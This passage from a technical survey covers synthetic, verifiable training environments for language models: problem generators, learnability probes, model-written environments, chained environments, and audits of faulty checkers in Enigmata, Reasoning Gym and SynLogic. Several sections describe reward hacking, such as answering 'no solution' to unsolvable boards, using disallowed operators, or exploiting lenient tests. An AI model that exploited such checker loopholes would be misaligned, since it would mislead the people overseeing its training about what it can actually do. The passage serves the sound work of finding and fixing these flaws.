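In the curricula above, a person decides what makes a problem harder. Singla and colleagues instead train a language model to write hard optimization problems. The prompt names a type of problem and a target size, and SCIP solves what the model writes. The reward uses N, the number of cases SCIP examines, and the gap between the optimum and SCIP's bound after it has added its initial cuts:

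hardness = 0.75 × (log N ÷ log 5,000) + 0.25 × (gap ÷ 10% of the optimum)

Each of the two fractions has a maximum of 1. If SCIP examines 1,207 cases, its bound is 4,510 and the optimum is 4,820, the hardness is 0.75 × 0.833 + 0.25 × 0.643, or 0.786. Hardness makes up 70% of the reward for a valid problem. The rest depends on how closely the problem matches the requested size and how unusual its structure is within the group.

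Training Gemma-4-12B this way made two of the three problem types harder. For problems with 171 to 225 variables, the median number of cases rose from 224 to 391 for choosing warehouse locations and from 81 to 364 for dividing a graph into two parts. Packing problems stayed easy. When the generator's training began at 171 to 225 variables, more and more outputs hit the length limit and scored zero, and Singla and colleagues stopped the run. Starting with smaller problems avoided this.

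A generator can produce false difficulty. This happened with a different version of the reward, which used another solver, HiGHS, and measured difficulty before the cuts. Many of the resulting problems contained constraints like "total shipments ≤ 1,000 × open", where "open" is 1 if a warehouse operates and 0 if it does not. A solver allows fractions when it computes its initial bound, so if shipments total 30, it can set "open" to 0.03 and count only 3% of the warehouse's cost. The bound is then far from the true optimum.

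SCIP's cuts correct much of this weakness. SCIP and Gurobi solved between a third and more than half of these problems without splitting them into cases, while HiGHS solved at most 6% this way. Much of the apparent difficulty was therefore specific to HiGHS. The reward favored constraints of this kind, but the prompt also included a request for them, so the reward was not the only cause.

The final version rejects such constraints, along with unbounded variables and extreme differences between coefficients. Singla and colleagues also solved the finished problems with HiGHS and Gurobi, which they had not used in training. The trained model's problems were the hardest in almost every comparison. A generator could still exploit a weakness that HiGHS and Gurobi share with SCIP. The problems proved useful for tuning solver settings, but Singla and colleagues did not train a language model to solve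 them. The effort SCIP needs may be a poor guide to which problems would be hard for such a model.

### Predicting which tasks are learnable

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, train a generator to write tasks that are learnable for a particular language model, the target model. A task counts as learnable if the target model solves it one, two or three times in eight attempts. Self-play systems, in which models write training tasks as well as solve them, usually measure learnability with real attempts, which is slow for software tasks because one attempt can take tens of minutes.

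Their method, PROPEL, has the target model attempt a few thousand tasks in a single round before the generator is trained. A small classifier called a probe then learns to predict whether a task is learnable. Its input is the internal activity of a frozen language model as it reads the task. While the generator trains, an invalid task gets a fixed penalty and a valid one gets the probe's score, so the target model does not have to attempt the generated tasks.

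Wolf and colleagues then tested newly generated tasks with real attempts. The table shows the share that were learnable.

| Task | Target model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a Python function from examples | Qwen2.5-3B | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Inferring a Python function from examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Math problems | Qwen2.5-3B | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Math problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6% | 27.9% |
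| Fixing bugs in held-out code repositories | Qwen3.5-27B | 9.8% | 19.6% |

The math figures include only problems on which two other models agreed on the answer. A bug counts as learnable if one or two of three attempts succeed, and the bug result comes from a single run.

Using real attempts as the reward worked less well. On Python tasks for the 3B model, it raised the learnable share to only 14.0% and took 53,664 attempts, compared with 22,592 for PROPEL. This is surprising because the probes' balanced accuracy was only 59% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Real attempts probably worked less well because they label each task only as learnable or not, so many groups of tasks get identical rewards, while the probe gives almost every task a different score. Consistent with this, the gains were more closely related to how much a probe's scores varied than to its accuracy.

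A generator can also exploit biases in the probe's scores. On Python tasks for the 3B model, the share of tasks on the most common topic, sorting and ordering, rose from 32% to 74%. Training with two probes and using the lower score reduced that share only to 69%, and the share of learnable tasks fell to about 17%.

Even a perfect probe would reward some useless tasks, because a low success rate can come from luck. A model that has to guess a number from 1 to 4 will succeed one to three times in eight attempts about 79% of the time, although there is nothing to learn. A Python function with a special case that none of the visible examples reveal could have the same effect. Wolf and colleagues kept the target models fixed, so they measured how often the tasks had the intended success rate, but not how much a model would learn from them.

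## Building many environments, by hand and by model

One generator can produce unlimited instances, but they are all the same kind of problem. Adding variety takes more environments, and each one needs a prompt, a generator and a checker that define the same task. People can write these parts, a language model can write them, or a program can combine existing environments. The choice affects the cost and who or what the correctness of the rewards depends on.

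### Writing environments by hand

RLVE-Gym, by Zeng and colleagues, is the largest hand-built collection of text environments, with 400. Many of its environments come from programming competitions. The others cover mathematical operations, optimization, classical algorithms, logic puzzles and NP-complete problems such as finding Hamiltonian paths.

In a programming competition, contestants write a program that solves the problem, but in RLVE-Gym the model has to work out the answer without running any code, and the environment runs the program to check it. One problem, from China's 2018 informatics olympiad, involves bubble sort, which arranges a list by swapping neighbors. The number of swaps it needs is always at least half the total distance between the numbers and their correct positions. The task is to count the orderings that need exactly this minimum and come later in dictionary order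 than a given one. For example, three orderings of 1, 2 and 3 come later than 2, 1, 3, and the minimum for each is two swaps. Two of them (2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2) need exactly two, but 3, 2, 1 needs three, so the answer is 2.

A program solves these problems far more reliably than a language model. Zeng and colleagues compare the exercise to teaching children to multiply by hand even though calculators exist, because the purpose is to practice the reasoning rather than to get the answer.

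The quality of the rewards depends on the code and judgment of the people who wrote the environments. Hand-written generators can also produce less variety than they appear to. The Sudoku generator starts from one standard solved grid, then swaps rows and columns and relabels the digits. For ordinary 9×9 puzzles, this produces variants of only one of about 5.5 billion essentially different grids. The positions of the blanks still vary, so this may not matter for training.

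Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write environments, but found it hard to maintain quality without human help. Some prompts were ambiguous. Generators could be slow or produce invalid or repetitive problems, and checkers could fail on answers in an unexpected form. The models also struggled to design tasks that are easier to check than to solve. The trial was preliminary and made no measured comparison, and its results depended on the models available at the time.

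Enigmata and SynLogic, both from 2025, are smaller hand-built collections. Enigmata contains puzzles such as tic-tac-toe and the 24 game, each with its own checker. Researchers also use it as a test set, for example in *SAT-RL*, and others have since audited its code. *SynLogic* has 35 tasks, including Minesweeper, Boolean expressions and tables with errors to correct. It sets the difficulty of its full version by what DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could solve. An easier version for 7-billion-parameter models omits eight tasks, including Minesweeper, because accuracy on them stayed at zero even at lower difficulty.

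A collection can also grow through translation, though this adds no new kinds of problem. In *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues translated the templates of 94 Reasoning Gym tasks so that they work in 14 languages, and changed the code where a direct translation would sound unnatural. Native speakers checked 10 of the languages.

### Having a model write the environments

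He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, let a model write environments and then filtered out the bad ones. Their pipeline, ReSyn, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all the model's work:

1. The model reads one problem from each part of two reasoning benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and KOR-Bench, and suggests topics. With some that He and colleagues added, there are about 100, such as "graph coloring" and "date calculation".
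2. For each topic, the model writes eight environments in Python.
3. The model then judges the code. An environment must either check answers without a stored solution or pose a task that is easy for a program but hard by hand. The model also reads sample questions, looking for missing information and loopholes. Environments that fail go back for revision, and He and colleagues discard any that fail again.
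4. The surviving environments generate problems at five difficulty levels.
5. The model attempts these problems. An environment stays only if the success rate falls significantly as the difficulty rises.

About half of the roughly 800 environments survived, leaving 418. They supplied 16,000 training problems.

In one of them, the model must find the cheapest path from the top left to the bottom right of a grid, moving only right or down:

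| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Always moving to the lower-cost neighbor gives a total cost of 25. Going down the left side and along the bottom gives 24, the minimum. The checker computes this minimum itself and compares it with the model's answer. As published, it accepts only digits directly between the answer tags, so a space before "24" would make the right answer fail. The general instructions to the model show a space there. Unless other code removes the space first, this is the kind of brittle checker that worried Zeng and colleagues.

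The last filter removes environments whose checkers reject everything, because their success rate is zero at every difficulty level. It would probably miss a checker that wrongly rejected a third of correct answers at every level, since the success rate would still fall as difficulty rose. The pipeline also uses one model to write, judge and attempt the tasks, so if the model misinterprets a rule the same way each time, nothing in the pipeline will expose the mistake. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), which describes another pipeline for logic tasks, also names reliable checking as the main difficulty. It uses a series of validation tests and an adversarial review to address this.

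He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the ReSyn problems for 400 steps:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The first result needs the most caution. Many of the topics came from BIG-Bench Hard, so the training covered similar skills even if it included none of the test questions. The gain also shrinks from 9.3 points to 2.8 when the prompt includes three worked examples, which suggests training partly replaced the help examples give. On the harder version, always giving the most common answer to each task would score 13.1%, only slightly less than the trained model. The math gains are more convincing evidence of transfer, since ReSyn contains no data from those benchmarks.

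He and colleagues also compared using checkers with rewarding matches to a reference answer. When the model wrote code to compute each reference answer, training gave 74.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, almost the same as the 75.2% with checkers. When the model worked out the reference answers in ordinary text, the score was only 68.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from using code to establish the answer, rather than from checking without a stored answer.

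A greater variety of environments also seemed to help. With the total number of problems fixed at about 16,000, training on 400 environments gave 75.2%, compared with 69.9% for 100 and 71.2% for 25. The drop from 25 to 100 environments suggests that the particular environments, or chance, also affected the results.

### Chaining environments together

Writing twice as many environments one at a time takes about twice as much work. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead used a method called RACES to combine existing ones. If one environment outputs a whole number and another takes a whole number as input, a program can join them. A set of 300 environments has 89,700 ordered pairs of different environments, though mismatched types rule out many of them.

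Here is an invented example with two steps, starting from 24:

- Step A adds the squares of the digits: 2² + 4² = 20.
- Step B triples the number and adds 1: 3 × 20 + 1 = 61.

RACES can turn chains into training problems in several ways. In the "sequential" form, the prompt lists both steps in order, and the model must give both results. The reward is the share of steps it gets right before its first mistake. Answering 20 and 60 earns 0.5 because only the first result is right, while answering 18 and 61 earns nothing because the first result is wrong.

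In the "sort" form, the model gets the start, the end and the shuffled steps, and must put the steps in an order that leads from 24 to 61. Doing B first gives 73 and then 58, so only A followed by B works. The checker runs the steps in the model's order and compares the result with 61, so it accepts any order that reaches 61. A random guess is right half the time with two steps, but with six steps there are 720 possible orders.

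The "select" form adds steps, such as "double the number", that the model must recognize as unnecessary. A fourth form, "parallel", puts several separate problems in one prompt without chaining them and averages their scores.

A program builds the chains by running environments on each other's outputs. It drops a step that crashes, takes more than two seconds or repeats an earlier result. It also drops results of 0 or 1 and whole numbers above 500, which would make the next step trivial or tedious.

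Running the code shows that a chain works, but not that each step's description matches its code. Xiang and colleagues check for mismatches beforehand by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 20 instances of each environment several times, and require a success rate above 95%. Some faulty environments could still pass, and longer chains are more likely to include one. If 5% of the environments were faulty, 26% of random six-step chains and 46% of 12-step chains would contain at least one.

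The table shows average scores on six outside benchmarks of coding, math, logic, instruction following and long documents.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 58.8 | 49.2 |
| 300 separate environments | 48.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| Combinations of 50 environments | 50.2 | | 50.8 |
| Combinations of 300 environments | 51.3 | 61.1 | 51.9 |

Combining 50 environments worked slightly better than training on 300 separately. For the two 14B models, combining all 300 added 2.5 and 1.0 points over separate training. Each comparison used the same number of problems, but a combined problem can contain up to 12 smaller ones, so the models probably did more reasoning per problem. Some of the gain may come from that.

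Longer chains did not clearly help. With the sequential form alone, the 4B model averaged between 50.7 and 51.2 at every chain length from two to six, with no steady trend. Longer chains also lowered the training reward, and the 4B model received almost no reward in the select form. Combining environments is less useful for a model that cannot yet do the separate steps.

### Self-play with a code interpreter

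Self-play removes the need for a fixed list of environments. In Absolute Zero (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one model proposes coding tasks and solves them, and a code interpreter checks the answers. For example, the model might write a short program and an input. The interpreter runs the program and records the output, which the model then has to predict without running the code.

The model does not have to know the answer to a task it proposes, because the interpreter finds it by running the program. When the program itself is the question, there is also no separate description that could contradict it. This avoids one source of error in ReSyn, where a model writes both the description of a task and the code that checks it. As the model improves, it can propose harder tasks.

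However, running a program in the interpreter does not show whether the task is worth learning. A program that adds up 50 arbitrary numbers runs just as well as one that needs a clever insight. Self-play therefore needs a measure of usefulness, such as PROPEL's estimated success rate. Zeng and colleagues preferred to write environments by hand because self-play can produce incorrect problems or checkers. That risk is greatest when the model describes its tasks in ordinary language.

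### Visual environments

In *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 520 environments with questions about generated images. The environments cover diagrams (144), math (131), spatial reasoning (111), patterns and logic (104), and counting (30). Yang and colleagues used language models to help write and debug parts of the generators.

The program computes the answer before it draws the picture. For a simple geometry problem, it picks two angles of a triangle, such as 55° and 70°, and computes the third as 180° − 55° − 70° = 55°. It then draws the triangle with an x at the third corner and picks one of several wordings for the question. The checker never has to interpret the image, but the drawing code has to be correct, because a misplaced label could make the stored answer wrong for the picture the model is given.

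Before training, Yang and colleagues tested each environment with four random seeds at each of four difficulty levels. About 99% of the 8,320 attempts to generate a problem succeeded. They rewrote the 18 environments that fell short of the top quality grade. They also ran an untrained 4-billion-parameter model, whose success rate fell from 72.8% at the lowest level to 41.3% at the highest, so the levels get harder on average.

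The test of the checkers was much weaker. It confirmed only that each checker accepted the correct answer and rejected one fixed wrong answer, so a checker that accepted other wrong answers could still pass.

Training improved the average score on ten outside benchmarks for all three models:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.9 | 43.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 63.4 | 66.5 |

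Yang and colleagues also trained the 4B model on one category at a time. Training on math raised its score on a set of maze problems by 20.0 points, compared with 16.7 points from training on spatial problems. They argue that the shared skill of reasoning in steps mattered more than the type of picture. Judging from the scores, however, the set appears to have only 30 mazes, so the difference between the two models would be a single maze. The averages are firmer evidence that variety helps. Training on all five categories gave an average of 55.2, compared with 52.8 to 54.6 for training on any one category.

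### Agent tasks built from solved problems

In most of the environments so far, the model reads a complete problem and gives one answer. An agent has to gather information and make a series of decisions, and an early mistake can limit its later options. Agent tasks are harder to score because the environment has to track every action and the checker has to judge the outcome.

In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a program first samples an optimization problem, and a solver finds the best possible result. A language model then turns the problem into a setting with a database and at least ten tools, using a passage from a real document for the names and details.

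In one type of problem, the agent manages a shop's inventory. It can see the stock, the prices and a forecast, but it has to use tools to learn about demand. Products share limited storage, so buying too much of one early leaves less room for others. At the end, the reward compares the agent's result with two values computed in advance:

reward = (agent's result − result of a simple default policy) ÷ (best possible result − result of the default policy)

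Suppose the default policy earns $400, the best possible plan earns $1,000 and the agent earns $850. The reward is then (850 − 400) ÷ (1,000 − 400), or 0.75. An agent that earns less than the default gets 0. The best plan assumes complete knowledge of demand, so even a perfect agent may not be able to reach 1.

A language model writes the tools, though none judges the result. If a tool updated the stock incorrectly, the agent would face a different problem from the one the solver solved. Shen and colleagues therefore run each environment before accepting it and, where they can, replay known decisions and compare the results with the solver's. In an audit of held-out environments, all ran and gave consistent results.

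The pipeline produced 3,300 environments at an estimated one to three cents each, or less than $100 in total. This estimate covers new environments within existing types of problem, while a new type still needs a mathematical model and a solver.

Shen and colleagues used three types of problem to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. They then presented five types of optimization problem in three ways:

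| Presentation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the whole problem and answers once | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| The model gets all the numbers but must act step by step | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| The model must also find the numbers with tools | 0.204 | 0.815 |

The untrained model could do the mathematics but failed to apply it over a series of decisions, even when it had all the numbers. In one seven-period task, it spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods and scored 0. The trained model planned for all seven periods and scored 1.

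The gains extended to eight types of problem that were not in the training data, though they were smaller where the decisions were less similar to those in training. Outside the generated environments, in a simulated online business that runs for 365 days, the average final balance over five runs rose from 54,294 to 182,844, above the 165,224 of Qwen3.7-Max. Several of the same researchers created that simulation, and five runs is a small sample. On ten selected parts of a separate test of tool use, the average rose only from 61.3 to 64.1.

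### Generated puzzles in released models

Like DeepSeek-R1, some later models have trained on generated puzzles as part of a much larger mix. Nvidia used Reasoning Gym to train *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), alongside math, coding, science, safety, instruction following and tool use. This training stage used 21 environments and 37 datasets, and the model made 16 attempts at each of the 256 prompts in a step.

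Nvidia found that training on all the environments together gave steady gains, while training on one at a time made the model much worse on other benchmarks. This supports using puzzles as part of a mix. But because the model trained on the puzzles alongside everything else, its final scores do not show how much the puzzles contributed.

For *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model that also handles images, Nvidia reused the text training data from earlier Nemotron 3 models. Its image training included about 12,000 game and puzzle prompts, in which the model reasons about the state of a game board, and about 28,000 prompts about charts, documents and other images with text. To leave room for improvement on every prompt, Nvidia ran the starting model eight times on each and kept only those it solved less than 80% of the time.

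Nvidia's larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) learned partly from teachers, which were versions of the model specialized in areas such as software engineering, office work, search, science and competitive coding. None of the teachers specialized in puzzles. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) described two further stages of image training with rule-based rewards. The first used 16,090 examples covering charts, documents, geometry and visual reasoning, and the second used 13,848 covering charts, documents, tables and reading text in images.

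## Mistakes in generators and checkers

Rewards can be wrong even when the solver is correct, because there can be bugs in the code that generates the problems, fills in the prompts, stores the reference answers or parses the model's output.

The most detailed evidence comes from Enigmata, the hand-built collection of 36 puzzle types. According to *Enigmata* (2025), all 36 checkers "undergo manual validation". In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) corrected or removed problems, prompts or checkers in 16 of the 36 types before using the puzzles to test a method of training several models in parallel.

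### Half the boards had no solution

The fifteen puzzle is the 4×4 version of the sliding puzzle, with 15 tiles and one gap. Enigmata asks for the shortest sequence of moves, or for a statement that no solution exists. Its generator tests whether each board is solvable, but the test contained two sign errors, and 3,070 of the 6,024 boards had no solution. A model could therefore earn about half the reward by answering "no solution" every time without examining the board, even though each rewarded answer was correct.

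A board is solvable if the number of inversions plus the number of rows the gap is above the bottom row is even. An inversion is a pair of tiles with the larger number first when the tiles are read row by row, skipping the gap. No move can change whether this total is even or odd.

A horizontal move changes neither the reading order nor the gap's row. A vertical move takes one tile past three others in the reading order. Each of the three pairs it forms with them either becomes an inversion or stops being one, so the number of inversions goes up or down by 1 or 3. The gap's row number also changes by 1, so the number of inversions plus the gap's row number always changes by an even amount.

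The solved board has no inversions and its gap is in the bottom row, so its total is 0. Sliding tile 12 down into the corner puts it after 13, 14 and 15, which makes three inversions. The gap is now one row up, so the total is 4. But lifting out and swapping tiles 14 and 15 on the solved board gives one inversion and a total of 1, and no sequence of moves can solve the resulting board. Purdue University's *Fifteen Puzzle Explorer* also proves the converse, that every board with an even total is solvable.

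Half of all 4×4 arrangements are unsolvable, as in the 3×3 version, so Enigmata's share of 51% is about what a generator would produce without testing for solvability. A small mistake in the test can have the same effect. On a 3×3 board, a vertical move takes a tile past two others in reading order, so the gap's row doesn't affect solvability. A programmer who applied that simpler rule to a 4×4 board would get the wrong result whenever the gap was one or three rows above the bottom.

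Xu and colleagues replaced the boards with new ones that they generated by moving backward from the solved position. For boards up to 14 moves deep, an exhaustive search confirmed the length of the shortest solution. For deeper boards, they used a search method that needs less memory.

### Right answers refused, wrong answers accepted

*Enigmata* includes this sample puzzle, in which every row, column and diagonal must have the same sum:

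| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 10 |
| ? | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | ? | 30 |

The top row adds up to 45, so the missing numbers are 25 and −5. But the checker didn't accept negative numbers, so it would have rejected the only correct answer. It also rejected 48.8% of the reference answers for this type of puzzle.

Other checkers were too strict because they relied on a stored answer. In Light Up, the player places bulbs to light a grid, and in a navigation task the model looks for the shortest route to a landmark. Both can have several correct answers, but the checkers accepted only the stored one. The stored Minesweeper answers left out some mines that a player could deduce, so the checker often rejected more complete answers. In a task about reordering cars to reduce color changes in a paint shop, the stored answer came from a shortcut method, so better solutions could exist. The checkers for two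 Hamiltonian-path tasks never accepted "no path", even when it was correct.

The rules of Countdown and the 24 game allow only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but the checkers for both games accepted other operators. Xu and colleagues note that this made reward hacking possible. If exponents were accepted, for example, a model could make 24 from 1, 1, 2 and 5 by writing 5² − 1 × 1.

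Countdown also had a faulty prompt. The prompt required every intermediate result to be a positive integer, but 27.2% of the reference solutions broke that rule. For example, 2 − 3 + 7 = 6 breaks it because 2 − 3 is negative. Xu and colleagues dropped the rule from the prompt and kept the solutions.

The table sorts the main faults by origin.

| Origin | Faults in Enigmata |
|---|---|
| Generator | Unsolvable fifteen-puzzle boards; crosswords with made-up words; 499 rule-finding problems whose examples fit more than one answer; 13,664 duplicates |
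| Prompt | No requirement in Light Up to light every cell; wrong description of the symbols in Slant; a Countdown rule that the references broke |
| Reference answer | Missing mines in Minesweeper; beatable solutions in car painting |
| Parser | Negative numbers refused in Magic Square |
| Rule check | Extra operators allowed in Countdown and the 24 game; "no path" never accepted; only one of several valid answers accepted in Light Up and navigation |

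The Magic Square fault might belong under "rule check", depending on whether the program failed to read negative numbers or read them but rejected them. The crosswords could not be repaired. Only 2.8% of those in the training data had real words for all their answers, and 84.8% of the clue-and-answer pairs in the evaluation data also appeared in the training data. Xu and colleagues removed the crosswords, leaving 35 types of puzzle.

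### Did the faults harm training?

Xu and colleagues trained models on the original collection and on the corrected one, then compared their accuracy during training. They describe this comparison as approximate. They left out the crosswords and gave each type of puzzle the same weight in both sets of results, but they did not retest the models from the original runs on the corrected puzzles.

Each group of models was therefore scored by a different test. The original checkers rejected a magic square containing −5 but accepted "no solution" as the answer to an unsolvable board. Any gap in accuracy between the groups reflects both what the models learned and how the checkers scored them. Testing both groups on the corrected puzzles would separate the two effects.

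### Similar faults in other libraries

Sileo and colleagues audited two other collections and confirmed serious faults in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine of SynLogic's generators. In one Reasoning Gym task, the model must say whether a pattern in the Game of Life, a grid simulation, will stop changing. The checker gives full reward to every non-empty answer because it converts both the answer and the reference to true-or-false values with a Python function that treats any non-empty text as true.

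A logic task in Reasoning Gym marks some invalid arguments as valid. For example, it accepts "all cats are animals" and "all dogs are animals" as proof that all cats are dogs. The task's validity test leaves out the rule that excludes this kind of argument.

In SynLogic's futoshiki puzzles, the model must fill a grid so that neighboring numbers agree with the "greater than" and "less than" signs between them. The generator fills a grid and then picks each sign at random, regardless of the numbers. With the default four signs, the stored solution fits all of them only one time in 16. SynLogic's Minesweeper reference answers also leave out mines that a player could deduce, the same fault as in Enigmata.

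To find these faults, Sileo and colleagues used language models to review the code, prompts, references and checkers. They also had a small model attempt easy problems, where mistakes are simple to spot, and examined every attempt that did not get full reward. Other models and then people reviewed the suspicious cases. Testing with a small model in this way can reveal a checker that rejects correct answers, but not one that accepts every answer, like the Game of Life checker.

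The numbers are not a fair ranking of the libraries, because Sileo and colleagues develop a competing library, had already corrected its faults, and knew whose code they were auditing.

### How often other checkers are wrong

Checkers are also often faulty outside puzzle collections, and whether they wrongly accept or wrongly reject answers depends on what they test. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report that programs comparing math answers with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. At least 99% of the answers these programs accept are right, but they reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average. For general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and the most common reasons for rejection were differences in language, formatting and notation.

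A math checker's settings strongly affect which correct answers it accepts. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of a set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on about half of them. Math checkers can also be too lenient. One configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

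Test suites for code mostly err by accepting wrong programs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger test suite rejected, though inspection found that only about half of those programs were wrong. In 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, a program that searched for loopholes found a wrong repair that passed the tests. Model-written tests can instead reject correct programs. In one study, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference repair.

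Almost all these rates were measured on fixed sets of answers rather than during training, and mainly in math and code. Puzzle checkers can also reject right answers and accept wrong ones, and Enigmata's did both. Rejecting right answers at random mostly slows learning, but a model may learn to exploit a checker that accepts wrong ones.

### Testing checkers before training

The simplest test is to submit the stored reference answers to the checker, which would have exposed the Magic Square fault. Sileo and colleagues run this test on every generator in their library. They also submit unrelated, malformed and empty answers to confirm that the checker does not accept everything or crash. They point out that passing these tests does not show that the answers are correct.

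In one of Reasoning Gym's integration problems, the symbolic-math program sometimes fails to solve the integral and stores the unsolved expression as the reference answer. The checker differentiates the answer, which turns the unsolved integral back into the original function, so the reference answer passes.

Altering correct answers is a better way to find checkers that are too lenient. In Countdown, for example, an altered answer could use a number twice or replace a plus sign with an exponent. Abrich (2026) tested the checkers of two benchmarks for software agents this way in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*. The checkers caught every planted omission and wrong value but missed some unrequested changes. In all six AppWorld tasks examined, the tests passed a run that made the same change twice. Having the tests also count the changes was enough to reject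 all six duplicates without rejecting any correct run. WorkArena's form checker, when applied once after submission, passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra field.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, automated this process with fuzzing, which tests software on many altered inputs. Ray wrote a deliberately faulty checker and a strict one for each of three tasks: simple arithmetic, commands for software tools, and short Python functions. The faulty math checker accepted the first number it found anywhere in the response. A program then generated answers with particular kinds of mistakes, such as contradictory results or commands with extra fields, and ran both checkers on them. The table shows the average of ten runs.

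| Task | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by faulty checker | Accepted by strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool commands | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python functions | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray planted the bugs, so these rates do not show how common such bugs are in real checkers. The zeros are unsurprising because the strict checkers had rules against the same kinds of mistakes. The problems were artificial, and Ray did not train a language model on them.

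The experiment is more useful for showing which repairs matter. In one sequence of repairs to the math checker, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut accepted wrong answers from 100 of 120 to 28. Rejecting contradictory answers made no further difference, but reading numbers more strictly removed the remaining 28.

Ray also tested existing software. Math-Verify, an open-source checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether this is a fault depends on what the prompt requires. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A checker can therefore have a low false-positive rate simply because it cannot read many answers. One tool for checking commands rejected all 80 wrong commands because it could not read any of them.

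### Comparing independent answers

Exhaustive search can test a generator's shortcuts on small problems. A board with two rows of four is a good test of the fifteen puzzle's parity rule. Purdue University uses this board to prove the rule before extending it to the full puzzle. The board has only 40,320 arrangements, and a search from the solved position should reach exactly the 20,160 that are solvable according to the rule. A 3×3 board would not expose a mistake about the gap's row, because the row doesn't affect solvability there. Exhaustive search could also reveal missing mines in Minesweeper and car painting solutions that can be improved.

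Larger problems need a second program, preferably one that other people wrote. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) generate problems in which new evidence can overturn a conclusion in *ArgGYM*. They compared their software with a separately written program on 11,400 sets of arguments, and the stored results matched in every case. The programs differed in how they identified rules with identical content, but scoring with the other program changed no model's overall score by more than 0.1 points.

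Programs can agree with each other and still contradict the prompt. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* includes a human audit of 100 problem types written by a model, each with an original checker and two more that a model derived independently. In five cases the checkers disagreed. In another five, all three agreed but contradicted the prompt. In one of these, the prompt allowed swaps in both directions, but the code restricted the direction.

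*HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems in Chinese, addresses this risk by comparing formal rules with the original text. Its developers look for situations that the formal rules allow but the text forbids, because these indicate a missing rule. They also remove one rule at a time and examine the situations that become possible. If the text permits one of them, the removed rule was too strict. A human expert makes the final decision.

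A problem may also be faulty if several models fail it. *Environment Duels* (2026) describes a test of 90 environments with four random seeds each. The developers flagged any instance that all nine models failed, with or without a hint. Two models then inspected the code and proposed winning moves, which the developers replayed. Three of the 360 instances met the criterion, and manual review found all three invalid. This method would probably miss Enigmata's unsolvable boards, because models could succeed on them by answering "no solution".

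### Bugs in the solver

Solvers can have bugs too. *Once4All* (2025) is a tool that looks for bugs in the family of solvers that includes Z3. It checks for crashes, opposite verdicts from two solvers on the same formula, and solutions that break the formula's constraints. Earlier researchers had collected about 3,700 formulas that triggered bugs in major solvers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a similar effort that led to 50 bug fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analyzing C programs. Frama-C also exposed bugs in the program that generated the test cases.

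Unlike a wrong solution, a solver's wrong "no solution" verdict is hard to detect, and it could make an ambiguous puzzle appear to have a unique answer. Requiring the solver to output a proof, or proof log, and checking it separately can catch such errors. SAT solvers can produce these proofs, and *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) cites methods for constraint solvers and some kinds of optimization. But proof logs would probably not have prevented the Enigmata faults that Xu and colleagues describe, because none of them was a bug in a general-purpose solver.

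Proof checkers need testing as well. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for proofs about small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel. Its developers proved that the checker accepts only valid proofs, then ran it and another checker without that guarantee on about 64 million altered proofs. None of these made the Keel checker crash, hang or leak memory. The tests exposed at least five bugs in the other checker, including two that the developers had not found any other way.

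## How models exploit a deterministic checker

DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks to avoid reward hacking. As another safeguard, Stojanovski and colleagues gave the tasks in Reasoning Gym large solution spaces. A model can earn reward on yes-or-no questions by always giving the more common answer, but repeating one answer does not work for Sudoku.

A large solution space protects against guessing, but not against a checker that tests something slightly different from what its designer wanted. It can even add to that risk, because a checker for a problem with many correct answers has to test for a property they all share, and some wrong answers may have that property too.

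### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

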